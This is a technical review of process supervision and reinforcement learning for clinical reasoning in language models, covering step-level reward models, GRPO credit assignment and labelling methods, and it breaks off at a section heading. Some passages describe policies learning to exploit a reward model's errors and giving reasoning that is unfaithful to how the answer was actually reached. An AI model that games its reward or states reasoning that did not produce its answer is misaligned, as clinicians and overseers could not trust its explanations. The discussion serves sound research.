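# Process supervision and multi-agent reinforcement learning for reliable clinical reasoning in language models

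## Outcome rewards, process rewards and what reliable clinical reasoning means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work through a patient's case in writing and then give a diagnosis. Developers can improve this ability by letting a model attempt many cases and rewarding the attempts that end in the right answer. Process supervision adds a reward or penalty for the reasoning steps that lead to the answer. Most of the medical work on it dates from 2025 and 2026, and some concerns systems in which several models share the diagnostic task.

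An invented case shows the purpose of rewarding a model's reasoning as well as its answer. A 64-year-old man becomes breathless ten days after a hip replacement. His pulse is fast, one calf is swollen, and a blood test finds a raised D-dimer (a fragment that the body releases as it breaks down clots). A model answers that he has a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the lung, and a scan confirms it. But the model's written reasoning relies on the false claim that a raised D-dimer proves a clot. Surgery by itself raises D-dimer, often for weeks, so the result is very weak evidence in this man. The stronger evidence for embolism is his swollen calf, fast pulse and recent operation.

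If the doctor reading that answer accepts that the blood test has settled the matter, she may start anticoagulant drugs without the scan. These drugs treat an embolism, but so soon after a hip replacement they can also cause serious bleeding. The same false rule would also lead to a diagnosis of embolism in the next breathless surgical patient, who has pneumonia. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) argue that stated reasons let clinicians work out why a machine's suggestion differs from an expert's. They find that the vast majority of work considers only the conclusion a model reaches, not the logic that leads to it.

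### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. The model correctly diagnosed the man's embolism, so the attempt earns full marks. Process supervision also scores the intermediate steps, so the faulty sentence about D-dimer would lower the score even though the diagnosis was right. A separate model often does the scoring. An outcome reward model gives the whole attempt one score, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the type of feedback from the type of scoring model, because a developer can train a PRM without collecting feedback on individual steps.

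The comparison between process and outcome supervision began with grade-school arithmetic. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version imitated worked solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision. Another learned only from whether its final answer was correct. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 22.3% and 23.5% respectively. Human annotators then checked solutions with correct final answers and found at least one faulty step in 11.4% of the imitator's and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators disagreed a good deal. The second figure ranges from 7.9% if both had to object to 31.7% if one objection was enough. One of the faulty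 solutions concerns a man who changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day. It reaches the correct total of 12 masks in two days, but one step states that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) studied the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions from a fixed model. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, well above the result for an outcome reward model. On recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8%, and a majority vote among the candidates 61.3%. Lightman and colleagues attributed the advantage to easier credit assignment, which means deciding which step earned or lost the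 reward. Step labels make this easier because they show where an error is, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one.

These experiments support narrower conclusions than are often drawn from them. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions only to set out its work in separate steps, and never trained it against the PRM's scores. They showed that step labels produce a reward model that is better at evaluating finished mathematical solutions, but not that training a model against it improves reasoning. Uesato and colleagues did train against reward models, with results too mixed to say simply that process supervision is better than outcome supervision. A reward model trained only on final answers agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%), and training against it reduced faulty reasoning to 5.5%.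 They attributed this to the fact that incorrect steps in arithmetic rarely lead to correct answers, so a reward model trained on answers learns to check steps. They expected this to hold less well in other domains.

### Why medicine is harder than arithmetic

A line of algebra either follows from the one before or does not, but diagnosis is mostly abductive, meaning that clinicians reason from findings back to the most likely explanation. Sim and Chen give the example of a patient with raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea, who may have an aneurysm or an ischaemic stroke. Either suspicion is reasonable, but neither can be proved from those facts. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) therefore judges each step by whether the inference is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, rather than by strict logical entailment.

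The words "at that point" matter because evidence arrives in pieces. Pneumonia may be the sensible leading suspicion for the breathless man before anyone has examined his calf, and may not be afterwards. A judge who knows how the case ended can easily mark down a step that was sound when the model took it. More than one route can also be sound. One physician might start with a chest scan and another with an ultrasound of the leg, and a judge with a single reference solution would wrongly penalise one of them.

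Steps are harder to judge when they are actions, such as ordering a test. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome, which makes the judgement of process depend on the outcome again. The same paper points out that a PRM is itself a learned judge whose errors a policy can learn to exploit. Human labels could help, but *Toward large reasoning models* (Xu, Hao et al., 2025) describes human annotation of step-by-step reasoning as often prohibitively expensive, and in medicine the annotators have to be clinicians.

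Correct answers seem to be a much weaker sign of correct steps in clinical reasoning than in arithmetic. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, describes a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed with 95% accuracy, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning traces. The survey also reports that around 90% of steps are medically accurate in most leading models. The two figures are compatible, because if each step has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a chain of eleven steps has about a 69% chance of containing at least one error.

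### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how this applies to a language model. The model being trained is called the policy. Its state is the case description plus everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A complete attempt at the case is called a rollout. Outcome supervision gives one reward, at the last token, while process supervision gives a reward at the end of every step. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce text that earned high rewards.

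A raw reward of 1 is hard to interpret, though. On an easy case every rollout earns it, and there is nothing to learn. The update needs a baseline, and an older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict one. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with that network. It samples several rollouts of the same case and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

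$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. (The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.)

Suppose the policy attempts the embolism case eight times and two rollouts give the right diagnosis, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets a normalized reward of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433$, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433$, about −0.58.

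Under outcome supervision, GRPO gives that one number to every token in the rollout. If one of the two correct rollouts weighs the calf and the operation, and the other includes the false claim that D-dimer proves a clot, both get +1.73, and training makes the false claim more likely along with the text around it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem and observes that even irrelevant preamble and filler receive credit. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) points out that when a wrong rollout is mostly sound but has an error near the end, training penalises the sound part as heavily as the error.

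Multiple-choice questions, a common format for medical training data, make the trouble worse. Two correct out of eight is exactly what a policy would average by guessing among four options. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the chance of a correct rollout into a part from reasoning and a part from luck. If a policy reasons its way to the answer with probability $p_r$ and otherwise guesses among $k$ options, the share of its correct rollouts that owe anything to reasoning is

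$$\frac{p_r}{p_r + (1-p_r)/k}$$

With four options and $p_r = 0.1$, this comes to about 31%. The advantage for a correct rollout also simplifies to $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts. A lone success therefore gets the largest advantage, which is 3.87 in a group of sixteen, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds.

Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantage for correct rollouts with one of constant size and trained a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Average accuracy, calculated from their published scores, rose from 38.5% under GRPO to 43.1% on four benchmarks with small answer sets, but only from 30.0% to 30.1% on four open-answer benchmarks. That pattern fits their diagnosis, but the fix is partial because a rollout that reaches the right answer by luck still receives as much credit as one in the same group that reaches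 it by reasoning. The scores also cover only the accuracy of mathematical answers, not the quality of the reasoning.

A serious counterargument comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), which proves that outcome-only GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided that the groups are large and that sound chains of reasoning reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. If $\alpha$ is the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, $\beta$ is the same chance for an unsound chain, $p_c$ is the share of chains that are sound, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then the expected advantage of a sound chain is $(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, so over many cases training makes sound reasoning more common, even though some unsound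 chains reach the right answer by luck.

The theorem looks right, but how strongly an outcome reward favors sound reasoning depends on the size of the gap $\alpha - \beta$. The rheumatoid arthritis figures suggest that this gap can be very small. If 68 traces in 100 contain an incorrect step and only 5 diagnoses in 100 are wrong, then at least 63 of the 68 flawed traces still ended in the right diagnosis. That puts $\beta$ at about 0.93 or higher and the gap at about 0.07 or lower. The calculation assumes that a survey's summary of one study is accurate and counts any trace with an incorrect step as unsound, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it shows how an outcome reward can favor sound reasoning, but only very weakly.

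*DeepSeekMath* also describes a process-supervised version of GRPO. A PRM scores each step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. In a three-step rollout with normalised scores of +0.5, −1.2 and +0.8, where the middle step makes the false claim about D-dimer, the tokens in each step get advantages of +0.1, −0.4 and +0.8 respectively. The false claim is now penalised even though the rollout ended correctly, but the sound opening step also loses most of its credit because its advantage includes the negative score for the later error.

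### Agents and multi-agent training

In this literature, an agent is a language model that plans, keeps a memory of what it has done, calls tools such as a drug database or a medical calculator, and acts on the results. Sim and Chen describe medical systems in which several agents have separate functions and challenge one another's conclusions, rather like a multidisciplinary team. Commonly, a supervisor agent assigns tasks to sub-agents and combines their results. For the breathless man, one sub-agent might summarise the record, another might read the scan report, and a third might look up the guideline.

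"Multi-agent reinforcement learning" can describe two different ways of training such a team. In the first, the developer trains a single agent, such as the supervisor, and freezes the others. The frozen sub-agents are then part of the environment, like the drug database, and the mathematics is the same as in ordinary single-agent training. The supervisor learns which sub-agents to query and how far to trust their replies. In the second, several agents learn at once. Because the other agents change with each update, behaviour that earned an agent a high reward earlier may stop working. The reward also has to be divided among the agents. If the team names the embolism correctly although the record-reading agent invented a symptom, a shared outcome reward reinforces the invention. This is the lucky-rollout problem again, with agents in the place of steps. Results from training with frozen sub-agents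 are therefore weak evidence about whether joint training would work.

### Five properties that "reliable" may name

In papers, "more reliable clinical reasoning" may mean any of five properties. These tend to occur together, but none guarantees another, as variations on the embolism case show.

| Property | Meaning | One without another |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The final diagnosis or decision is right | The model names the embolism, but on the false ground that D-dimer proves a clot |
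| Medically correct steps | Each statement and inference is clinically defensible | The model weighs the calf, pulse and operation properly and concludes embolism; the scan shows pneumonia |
| Procedural alignment | The steps match those that a clinical standard or expert record prescribes | The model estimates the clinical probability and then orders the scan, as the guideline prescribes, but misreads the scan report |
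| Grounding | The evidence that a claim cites supports it | The model quotes the D-dimer result accurately from the record, but skips the probability estimate that the guideline puts first |
| Faithfulness | The stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer | The model states the false D-dimer rule, and that rule really did produce its answer |

A model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, or a wrong answer through partly correct reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports one case of each. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a physician reviewed seven chains of reasoning, including one about flushing caused by the drug niacin that followed a sound diagnostic path but chose the wrong treatment. That paper also describes a case in which the model DeepSeek R1 recommended surgery for a patient with a threatened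 limb and skipped the anticoagulation step. The model's answer was also wrong, so this case is not an example of faulty procedure with a correct answer.

A much larger comparison, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), provides contrary evidence. It scored both diagnosis and reasoning for 3,033 case-model pairs across ten models, and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two scores. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. That conclusion is too strong, because the models wrote their reasoning to justify the diagnosis they gave, and the reasoning scored well if it cited the relevant patient data and closely matched an expert panel's. A model that reached the panel's diagnosis, even by pattern-matching, can more easily write a justification that resembles the panel's. The correlation does suggest that a correct diagnosis with a rationale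 very different from the panel's is uncommon in such data, which is a reason for caution in generalising from the rheumatoid arthritis study.

Two models can reach the same correct diagnosis but differ in how well their reasoning is grounded in the case. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a blinded physician compared two models' reasoning on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly. The specialised *MedGuideX* model did better, most clearly on completeness and on use of the case evidence. The paper calls the latter "evidence faithfulness", a common usage that is easily confused with the last property in the table. Outcome-only training can weaken grounding, because a rollout that invents a finding but names the right disease still receives the full advantage.

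Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to establish because reading the text is not enough; someone has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes one such test on medical exam questions, in which each reasoning step is blanked out in turn, the model is run again, and the step counts as causal if the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that a test of this kind by Afolabi and colleagues found only about 10% of steps to be individually causal, and that removing a step improved the answer about as often as it harmed it. A step can still matter without being individually causal, because a chain with two sufficient reasons will reach the same answer if either is removed. Afolabi and colleagues' study was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

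*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) edited the question instead of the reasoning. On average across its models, 72.9% of clinically meaningful edits neither showed up in the written reasoning nor changed the answer. This is worrying, but it may be evidence of insensitivity more than of unfaithfulness. If the new finding did not affect the answer, reasoning that left it out may have been accurate. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the destructive edits behind that figure, so keeping it was usually not a mistake.

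Other researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and call the reasoning unfaithful if the hint influences the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied general multi-step questions and found that many of the chains that failed this test were faithful by other measures, more than half in some models. Models also mentioned the hint far more often when they had room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings, which suggests that many omissions came from the models shortening their reasoning.

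## Defining and labelling the steps of a clinical argument

Before a developer can reward a step, someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. A line of working serves well enough as a step in school algebra, but a clinical argument has no such natural unit. The choice of unit determines which errors a reward can penalize.

### What counts as a step

Suppose a model writes this about the breathless man in the embolism case:

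> His D-dimer is raised, which proves that he has a clot. He had a hip replacement ten days ago. Pulmonary embolism is the most likely diagnosis, so he needs a CT scan.

If each sentence is a step, the judge can give only one mark to "His D-dimer is raised, and a raised D-dimer proves a clot", which joins a true observation to a false inference. A low mark discourages the accurate report of the blood result along with the false rule. If each inference is a step, the judge can pass the observation and fail the rule. This takes extra work, because a person or a model has to split the text, and will sometimes split it badly.

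With either unit, a labeller cannot penalise the model for omitting the swollen calf, because there is no sentence to mark down. A developer who treats each category of evidence (history, examination, blood tests, imaging) as a step will find the examination step empty. But the same checklist would record the blood tests as covered, even though everything the model said about them was wrong. Experts following a standard procedure can supply labels by category, as in the later case study of gene–disease evidence.

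If the model can look things up, a step may be a search. Training could then reward the query "causes of raised D-dimer after surgery" before the model draws any conclusion from the results. In a clinical note, the natural step is a claim, and the judge checks whether the conversation supports it. The entry "He needs a CT scan" is correct only if the doctor said so, even if the scan would be sensible.

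The size of a step also affects the overall score, because some PRMs score a whole text by multiplying the scores of its steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so a fuller account scores lower than a shorter one of the same quality. Using the lowest step score instead weakens this effect, but a longer text still has more chances to contain a low score.

Once the steps are defined, the most direct way to label them is to ask clinicians. Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 step labels for mathematics. At one minute each, the same number of medical labels would take more than 13,000 hours. *MedZERO* (2026) notes that difficult cases also need time for adjudication. Developers have therefore looked for ways to have models do most of the labelling.

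### Judging each step against retrieved guidelines

One way to label steps is to have a large model mark each one after reading medical documents. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 11,700 exam-style questions, most of them from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing examination. A policy wrote 16 rollouts with numbered steps for each question, and the developers discarded those with fewer than three or more than nine steps. A search system then fetched 100 documents each from clinical guidelines, textbooks, a clinical reference work and a collection on rare diseases, and kept the 32 that ranked highest, cut to fit the space available. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model, read the documents, the question, the correct answer and the rollout, and marked every step 1 or 0.

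These labels became the training data for a much smaller PRM with 8 billion parameters. It takes the question, documents and rollout as input, but not the correct answer, and outputs the probability that each step is sound. The commercial model's labels cost about $20 in total.

The method can separate good steps from bad ones within a failed rollout. In one of the paper's examples, a patient may have the eye disease that accompanies an overactive thyroid. In its first two steps, the policy sensibly connects the symptoms to the thyroid. In the fifth, it attributes the double vision to an overactive sympathetic nervous system, when the cause is autoimmune inflammation in the eye socket. It then chooses the wrong option. The judge passed the first two steps and failed the fifth and sixth, as the human experts did.

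To test the labels more widely, a physician and two senior medical students marked 180 steps from 30 rollouts. The judge's labels correlated with theirs at 0.74 on questions that the policy found easier and at 0.71 on hard questions. Labels based on continuations, the method described next, reached 0.64 or 0.70 on the easier questions, depending on the version, but only 0.34 or 0.31 on the hard ones. This large difference on hard questions comes from three questions with five rollouts each, so it could easily change with another three. The next section covers *MedPRMBench* (2026), a common test of step judges that includes the released Med-PRM model, along with other checks on judges.

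Yun and colleagues also used the PRM to choose among 64 rollouts from an untuned Llama model. Choosing the rollout whose lowest-scoring step scored highest gave an average accuracy of 72.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.0% for a majority vote. PRMs trained on continuation labels did worse than the vote, at 69.0% and 67.5%. Even without the retrieved documents, a PRM trained on a large model's direct judgements beat both, so the guidelines account for only part of the gain. All of these figures measure whether the chosen answer was right, so they are indirect evidence that the step labels were correct.

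The main weakness is that the judge has access to the correct answer. Under the labelling prompt, it must give 0 when the explanation does not match that answer, which makes the hindsight described earlier more likely. The search is also biased towards the correct answer, because during training its query includes a rollout that reached it. The documents it finds may therefore contain little about a false claim in another rollout.

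The prompt also introduces the text to be judged as a "wrong solution", although the training data include rollouts with correct answers, such as the D-dimer rollout. When the prompt calls a solution wrong but its final diagnosis is right, the judge may grade the reasoning too harshly or too leniently. The 180 expert labels cannot show which, because the paper does not report agreement separately for rollouts with correct answers.

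### Scoring a step by its continuations

Another way to label a step is to see what happens next. The policy continues from the step several times, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's value:

$$v_i = \frac{\text{continuations from step } i \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all continuations from step } i}$$

A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. The method needs only a question whose answer a program can check, and no medical judgement.

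When this method labels the false step "a raised D-dimer proves a clot", the policy continues from it eight times and names pulmonary embolism in seven. The soft label is 7/8, or 0.875, and the hard label is 1. The false step scores this high because the case description still includes the calf, the pulse and the operation, and the policy can diagnose embolism from those.

The false step could even score higher than a true one, because its rule happens to point towards the right answer. A careful step, saying that D-dimer means little so soon after surgery, leaves pneumonia as a possible diagnosis. If six of its eight continuations then reach embolism, it scores 0.75, against 0.875 for the false step. Averaging over eight continuations reduces the effect of luck in a single attempt, but the label has the same fault as outcome supervision because it still depends on the answer and not on whether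 the step is true.

Hard cases produce the opposite error. Suppose a sound early step leaves the policy with a one-in-ten chance of finding a rare diagnosis. There is a 43% chance that all eight continuations will fail, which would give the step a label of 0. This probably explains why the continuation labels agreed poorly with the experts on Med-PRM's hard questions, where the policy was right less than 10% of the time.

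Jiang, Liao and colleagues tried to repair the method in *MedS3*. They started with 8,000 cases from 16 public datasets and let an 8-billion-parameter policy explore each case as a tree in which every node is a reasoning step. The search picks a promising node and generates several possible next steps. To estimate the value of each new step, the policy answers directly from that step several times. It uses more of these trials near the start of the argument (15 at the first step) and never fewer than three. The values of later steps are then used to update those of earlier ones. For example, a step with a value of 0.2 whose only continuation has a value of 0.4 moves halfway, to 0.3.

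Their "dual-side" label looks backward as well as forward:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} \lceil v_i - \max(0,\; v_{i-1} - v_{i+1}) \rceil & \text{if } v_i < v_{i-1} \\ \lceil v_i \rceil & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, so any value above 0 becomes 1. The published formula also has a weight on the subtracted term, which the developers set to 1. Suppose the value is 0.8 before a step, 0.3 at the step and 0.4 after it. A hard label would be 1, since some continuations succeed. The dual-side rule subtracts the overall fall of 0.4 (from 0.8 to 0.4) from 0.3, giving −0.1, which rounds up to 0. A step that sent the argument in the wrong direction is therefore labelled 0 even if the policy later reached the right answer by chance. If the policy recovers fully at the next step, nothing is subtracted, so the rule does not penalise useful self-correction.

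The rule does far less for the D-dimer step. If the values before, at and after it are 1, 0.875 and 1, there is nothing to subtract, and 0.875 rounds up to 1. A step with a value of 0.875 fails only if the value falls by at least 0.875 between the steps before and after it, for example from 1 to 0.125. A false claim that the policy can safely ignore never causes such a drop. The rule therefore works almost exclusively for errors that lead to a wrong diagnosis.

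The reported gains are real, but they are in answer accuracy. The MedS3 policy alone averaged 68.4% on 11 benchmarks. Using a PRM to pick the best of 32 rollouts raised this to 70.0% when the PRM was trained on one-sided hard labels and to 73.1% when it was trained on the dual-side labels. Jiang and colleagues compare the 73.1% with the scores of other models that had only one attempt, which overstates the benefit of the training. They also had GPT-4o score the reasoning of several models, and MedS3 came first, but an overall score cannot show whether individual labels were right.

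The MedS3 PRM did less well when Yun and colleagues used it to choose among their 64 Llama rollouts. Its choices averaged 68.8%, slightly below the majority vote. They were testing a competitor's model on rollouts from a policy it was not paired with, so the result may understate its performance in its own system.

The guideline method addresses the 0.875 problem more directly because the judge checks the claim itself. If it retrieves a passage stating that surgery raises D-dimer, it can reject the false claim regardless of how many continuations succeed. However, it has to find the right passage and assess the claim without being influenced by the fact that the man did have an embolism. Continuation labels seem better suited to finding where a failed argument went wrong.

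### Inserting errors into good text

Developers can create errors deliberately instead of searching for them. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* for notes that a language model writes from a doctor-patient conversation. They worked on the "assessment and plan", the part of the note that lists each problem and what the doctor intends to do about it.

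Physicians helped to define the steps. The description of each problem is a step, and so is every sentence beneath it. An extra step after each problem is used to judge whether the account of that problem is complete, and another after all the problems does the same for the whole note. These completeness steps let the PRM record omissions. Without them, it would tend to favour short notes because they have fewer sentences that could be wrong.

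The team started with 1,272 synthetic conversations, each with a note it treated as correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a pool of errors for each note, and physicians on the team inspected them. Some errors change a detail, such as left to right or one month to six. Others add a symptom or treatment that nobody mentioned, or make a clear instruction too vague to be useful. The team swapped these errors into the notes at random and also deleted some steps and whole problems. It knew the label of every step because it had placed every error itself. This produced 9,680 faulty notes with between four and five errors each. The team also paraphrased some of the correct sentences so that the PRM would not learn to treat unfamiliar wording as a mistake.

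In one example, a patient had a strained neck after a car accident, and the conversation mentioned an MRI scan and a return visit in one week. A faulty note left out the MRI, and the PRM gave a completeness score of 0.11. The note also put the follow-up at one month, and the PRM scored that sentence 0.007.

The PRM picked the correct note from among faulty versions in 79 of 80 new cases (98.8%). Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, did so in 75. A different model wrote the test notes, but the developers inserted the errors using the same procedure as in training. The result shows that the PRM can find the kinds of errors it was trained on, but not that it can find the errors that language models make on their own.

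The harder test used notes with no inserted errors. Given three notes per case, the PRM chose the one that physicians preferred in 45 of 80 cases (56.2%), compared with 40 for Gemini and about 27 expected by chance. The five-case lead over Gemini is too small to support a strong conclusion. Preferences also vary by specialty. The team's note format came from internal medicine, and the obstetricians and emergency physicians they consulted often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whom it should address.

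Wang and colleagues found that training on step labels improves a model's performance even when the step scores are ignored. They trained a comparison model on the same notes with only one overall label per note, and it performed clearly worse than the step-trained model when both gave only an overall score.

The method treats every unaltered sentence as correct, so any mistake in the original note enters the training data as a good example. The inaccuracies and inventions it inserts are departures from the conversation, not from medical knowledge. If the doctor wrongly tells the breathless man that his D-dimer proves a clot, a note that records this accurately should still be labelled correct. In the first section's terms, the labels measure grounding and completeness much more than medical correctness.

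For diagnostic reasoning, a developer would have to insert different errors, such as treating a finding as evidence for a diagnosis when it is evidence against it, or using a test result to rule out more than it can. That seems feasible, but clinicians would need to say which errors matter and check that the inserted errors resemble real ones.

### Comparing reasoning with a graph of critical evidence

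The fourth approach is to write down what a good argument should contain and measure how much of it the policy reproduces. For *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in fewer than half of 16 attempts. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to four tries to write an explanation for each question, and kept the first one that ended in the right answer.

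Three other models turned each explanation into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (calf swelling, suggests, deep vein thrombosis). A statement entered the graph if at least two of the three models had extracted it. A program then worked backwards from the diagnosis to everything that led to it and removed shortcuts. For example, if the graph contained a path from the operation to a leg clot and from the leg clot to the embolism, the program deleted any direct link from the operation to the embolism, so that the policy has to state the intermediate step. The dataset has about 10,000 cases.

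During training, a model converts each rollout into a graph of the same kind, and the reward for reasoning adds up three measures:

$$R_{\text{reason}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{node}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{struct}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{chain}}$$

Here $R_{\text{node}}$ measures how well the rollout's concepts cover those in the reference graph, $R_{\text{struct}}$ is the share of reference statements that the rollout reproduces, and $R_{\text{chain}}$ is the share that it reproduces in one connected piece. The complete reward weights reasoning at 0.3, the final answer at 0.6 and the output format at 0.1.

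A reference graph for the embolism case might contain four statements: the hip replacement raises the risk of a leg clot, the swollen calf suggests a leg clot, a leg clot can cause an embolism, and a fast pulse fits an embolism. A rollout that includes every concept but omits the statement that a leg clot can cause an embolism scores 1 for concepts and 0.75 for statements. Its largest connected piece contains only the two statements linking the hip replacement and the swollen calf to a leg clot, so it scores 0.5 for the chain. Its reasoning score is 0.825.

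A second rollout makes all four statements, adds that a raised D-dimer proves a clot, and still scores a perfect 1. All three measures calculate the share of the reference that the rollout recovered, so a false addition doesn't lower the score. The paper describes the middle measure as penalising false links between concepts, but a false link only fails to earn credit. Half of the reasoning score comes from mentioning the right concepts, whatever the rollout says about them. A developer could add a penalty for unsupported statements, but the judge would have to distinguish false additions from true ones that are missing from the reference.

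The developers kept an explanation as a reference if its answer was right, so an unsound argument that reached the right answer by luck can become the standard for later ones. They used another model to check 1,000 explanations against the published case reports and found that the explanations contained only 82% of the key evidence. Each case also has just one reference graph, so a policy that reasons soundly by another route scores lower.

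Training with the graphs improved answers. On MedCase, a set of open-ended diagnostic questions, the original Llama model's accuracy was 16.8%. It rose to 28.7% after the model imitated explanations written from the graphs, and then to 31.6% after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from imitation. The reinforcement learning took three days on eight H100 graphics processors.

Mu and colleagues also compared the reasoning of five models, using 2,000 correct answers from each so that differences in accuracy would not affect the comparison. Three language models scored the reasoning out of 10, giving MedCEG 8.64 and the next best model 7.89. AlphaMed, which was trained only on outcomes, matched MedCEG's 75.4% accuracy on MedQA but scored 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence. One of its answers gives the diagnosis before the analysis that should support it, and the experts gave that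 answer 0 for coherence.

This is some of the more direct evidence that models with equal accuracy can differ in the quality of their reasoning. But it does not isolate the effect of the graph reward, because MedCEG was also trained on explanations rewritten in a clear standard form, which graders may favour. Human experts scored 500 of the answers, and their scores were within half a point of the models' average 73.6% of the time.

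### Choosing a method

Some clinical tasks have written rules complete enough for a program to check the steps, though bedside diagnosis rarely does. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses such checks for risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge how far a study's design may have distorted its results. Guidelines set out the criteria and the order of decisions. Training on the rule-checked steps gave F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, up to 6.5% higher than training on checkable outcomes alone.

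For most diagnostic reasoning, labels from a judge with access to guidelines look like the best starting point, because this is the only one of the four methods that checks whether a medical claim is true. Developers should still have clinicians check a sample of the labels, with much of it drawn from rollouts that reached the right answer, where false steps are hardest to catch. If the judge mislabels about 20% of steps in these rollouts, checking around 250 labels, each from a different rollout, would estimate the error rate to within five percentage points. This would take one clinician a little over eight hours at two minutes per label. Clinicians can also write the marking criteria themselves, which is part of reward design.

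| Labelling method | Clinical task it suits | Typical error | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with retrieved guidelines | Diagnosis and treatment questions where published guidance settles the facts | Hindsight from knowing the answer; the relevant passage is missing | A sample check; Med-PRM used one physician and two students for 180 steps |
| Continuations | Questions with one checkable answer, to find where a failed argument went wrong | Passes harmless-looking false steps in easy cases; fails sound steps in hard ones | None to produce labels, but a sample check is needed and MedS3 reports only a model's scores |
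| Inserted errors | Notes and summaries that must match a source | Misses kinds of error that nobody inserted, and mistakes in the original text | Substantial at the start, to define steps and errors and inspect examples; again for each new specialty |
| Evidence graph | Diagnostic cases with a known answer and one main line of argument | Ignores false additions; marks down other sound routes | None to build MedCEG's graphs; a clinician should review a sample of them before training |
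| Fixed rules | Assessments with written criteria, such as risk of bias | Cannot judge anything outside the rules | Mostly spent already in writing the standard; some to check that the program follows it |

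## Checking the model that judges the steps

A policy trained on a faulty judge's scores learns to repeat the judge's errors. For example, training can teach the policy to claim that a raised D-dimer proves a clot if the judge accepts that claim, or to leave out careful statements of uncertainty if the judge rejects them. Developers should therefore test a judge on steps with known correct labels before training on its scores.

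### What to measure

Suppose a rollout on the embolism case has eight steps. Step 3 contains the false D-dimer rule, step 6 relies on it, and the other six are sound. A judge flags steps 3 and 5. It caught one of the two errors (50%) and accepted five of the six sound steps (83%). It also found the first error, which is worth measuring separately because later errors often follow from the first. If the judge had also flagged step 2, it would still get credit for finding the first error under a lenient measure, but not under a strict one, because its earliest flag would be on a sound step.

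Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. If 90% of steps are sound, a judge that accepts every step is 90% accurate but detects none of the faulty ones.

The correct labels come from physicians, who do not always agree, so a test should also report how often two physicians give the same step the same label. Cohen's kappa adjusts this rate for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

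### How the developers built MedPRMBench

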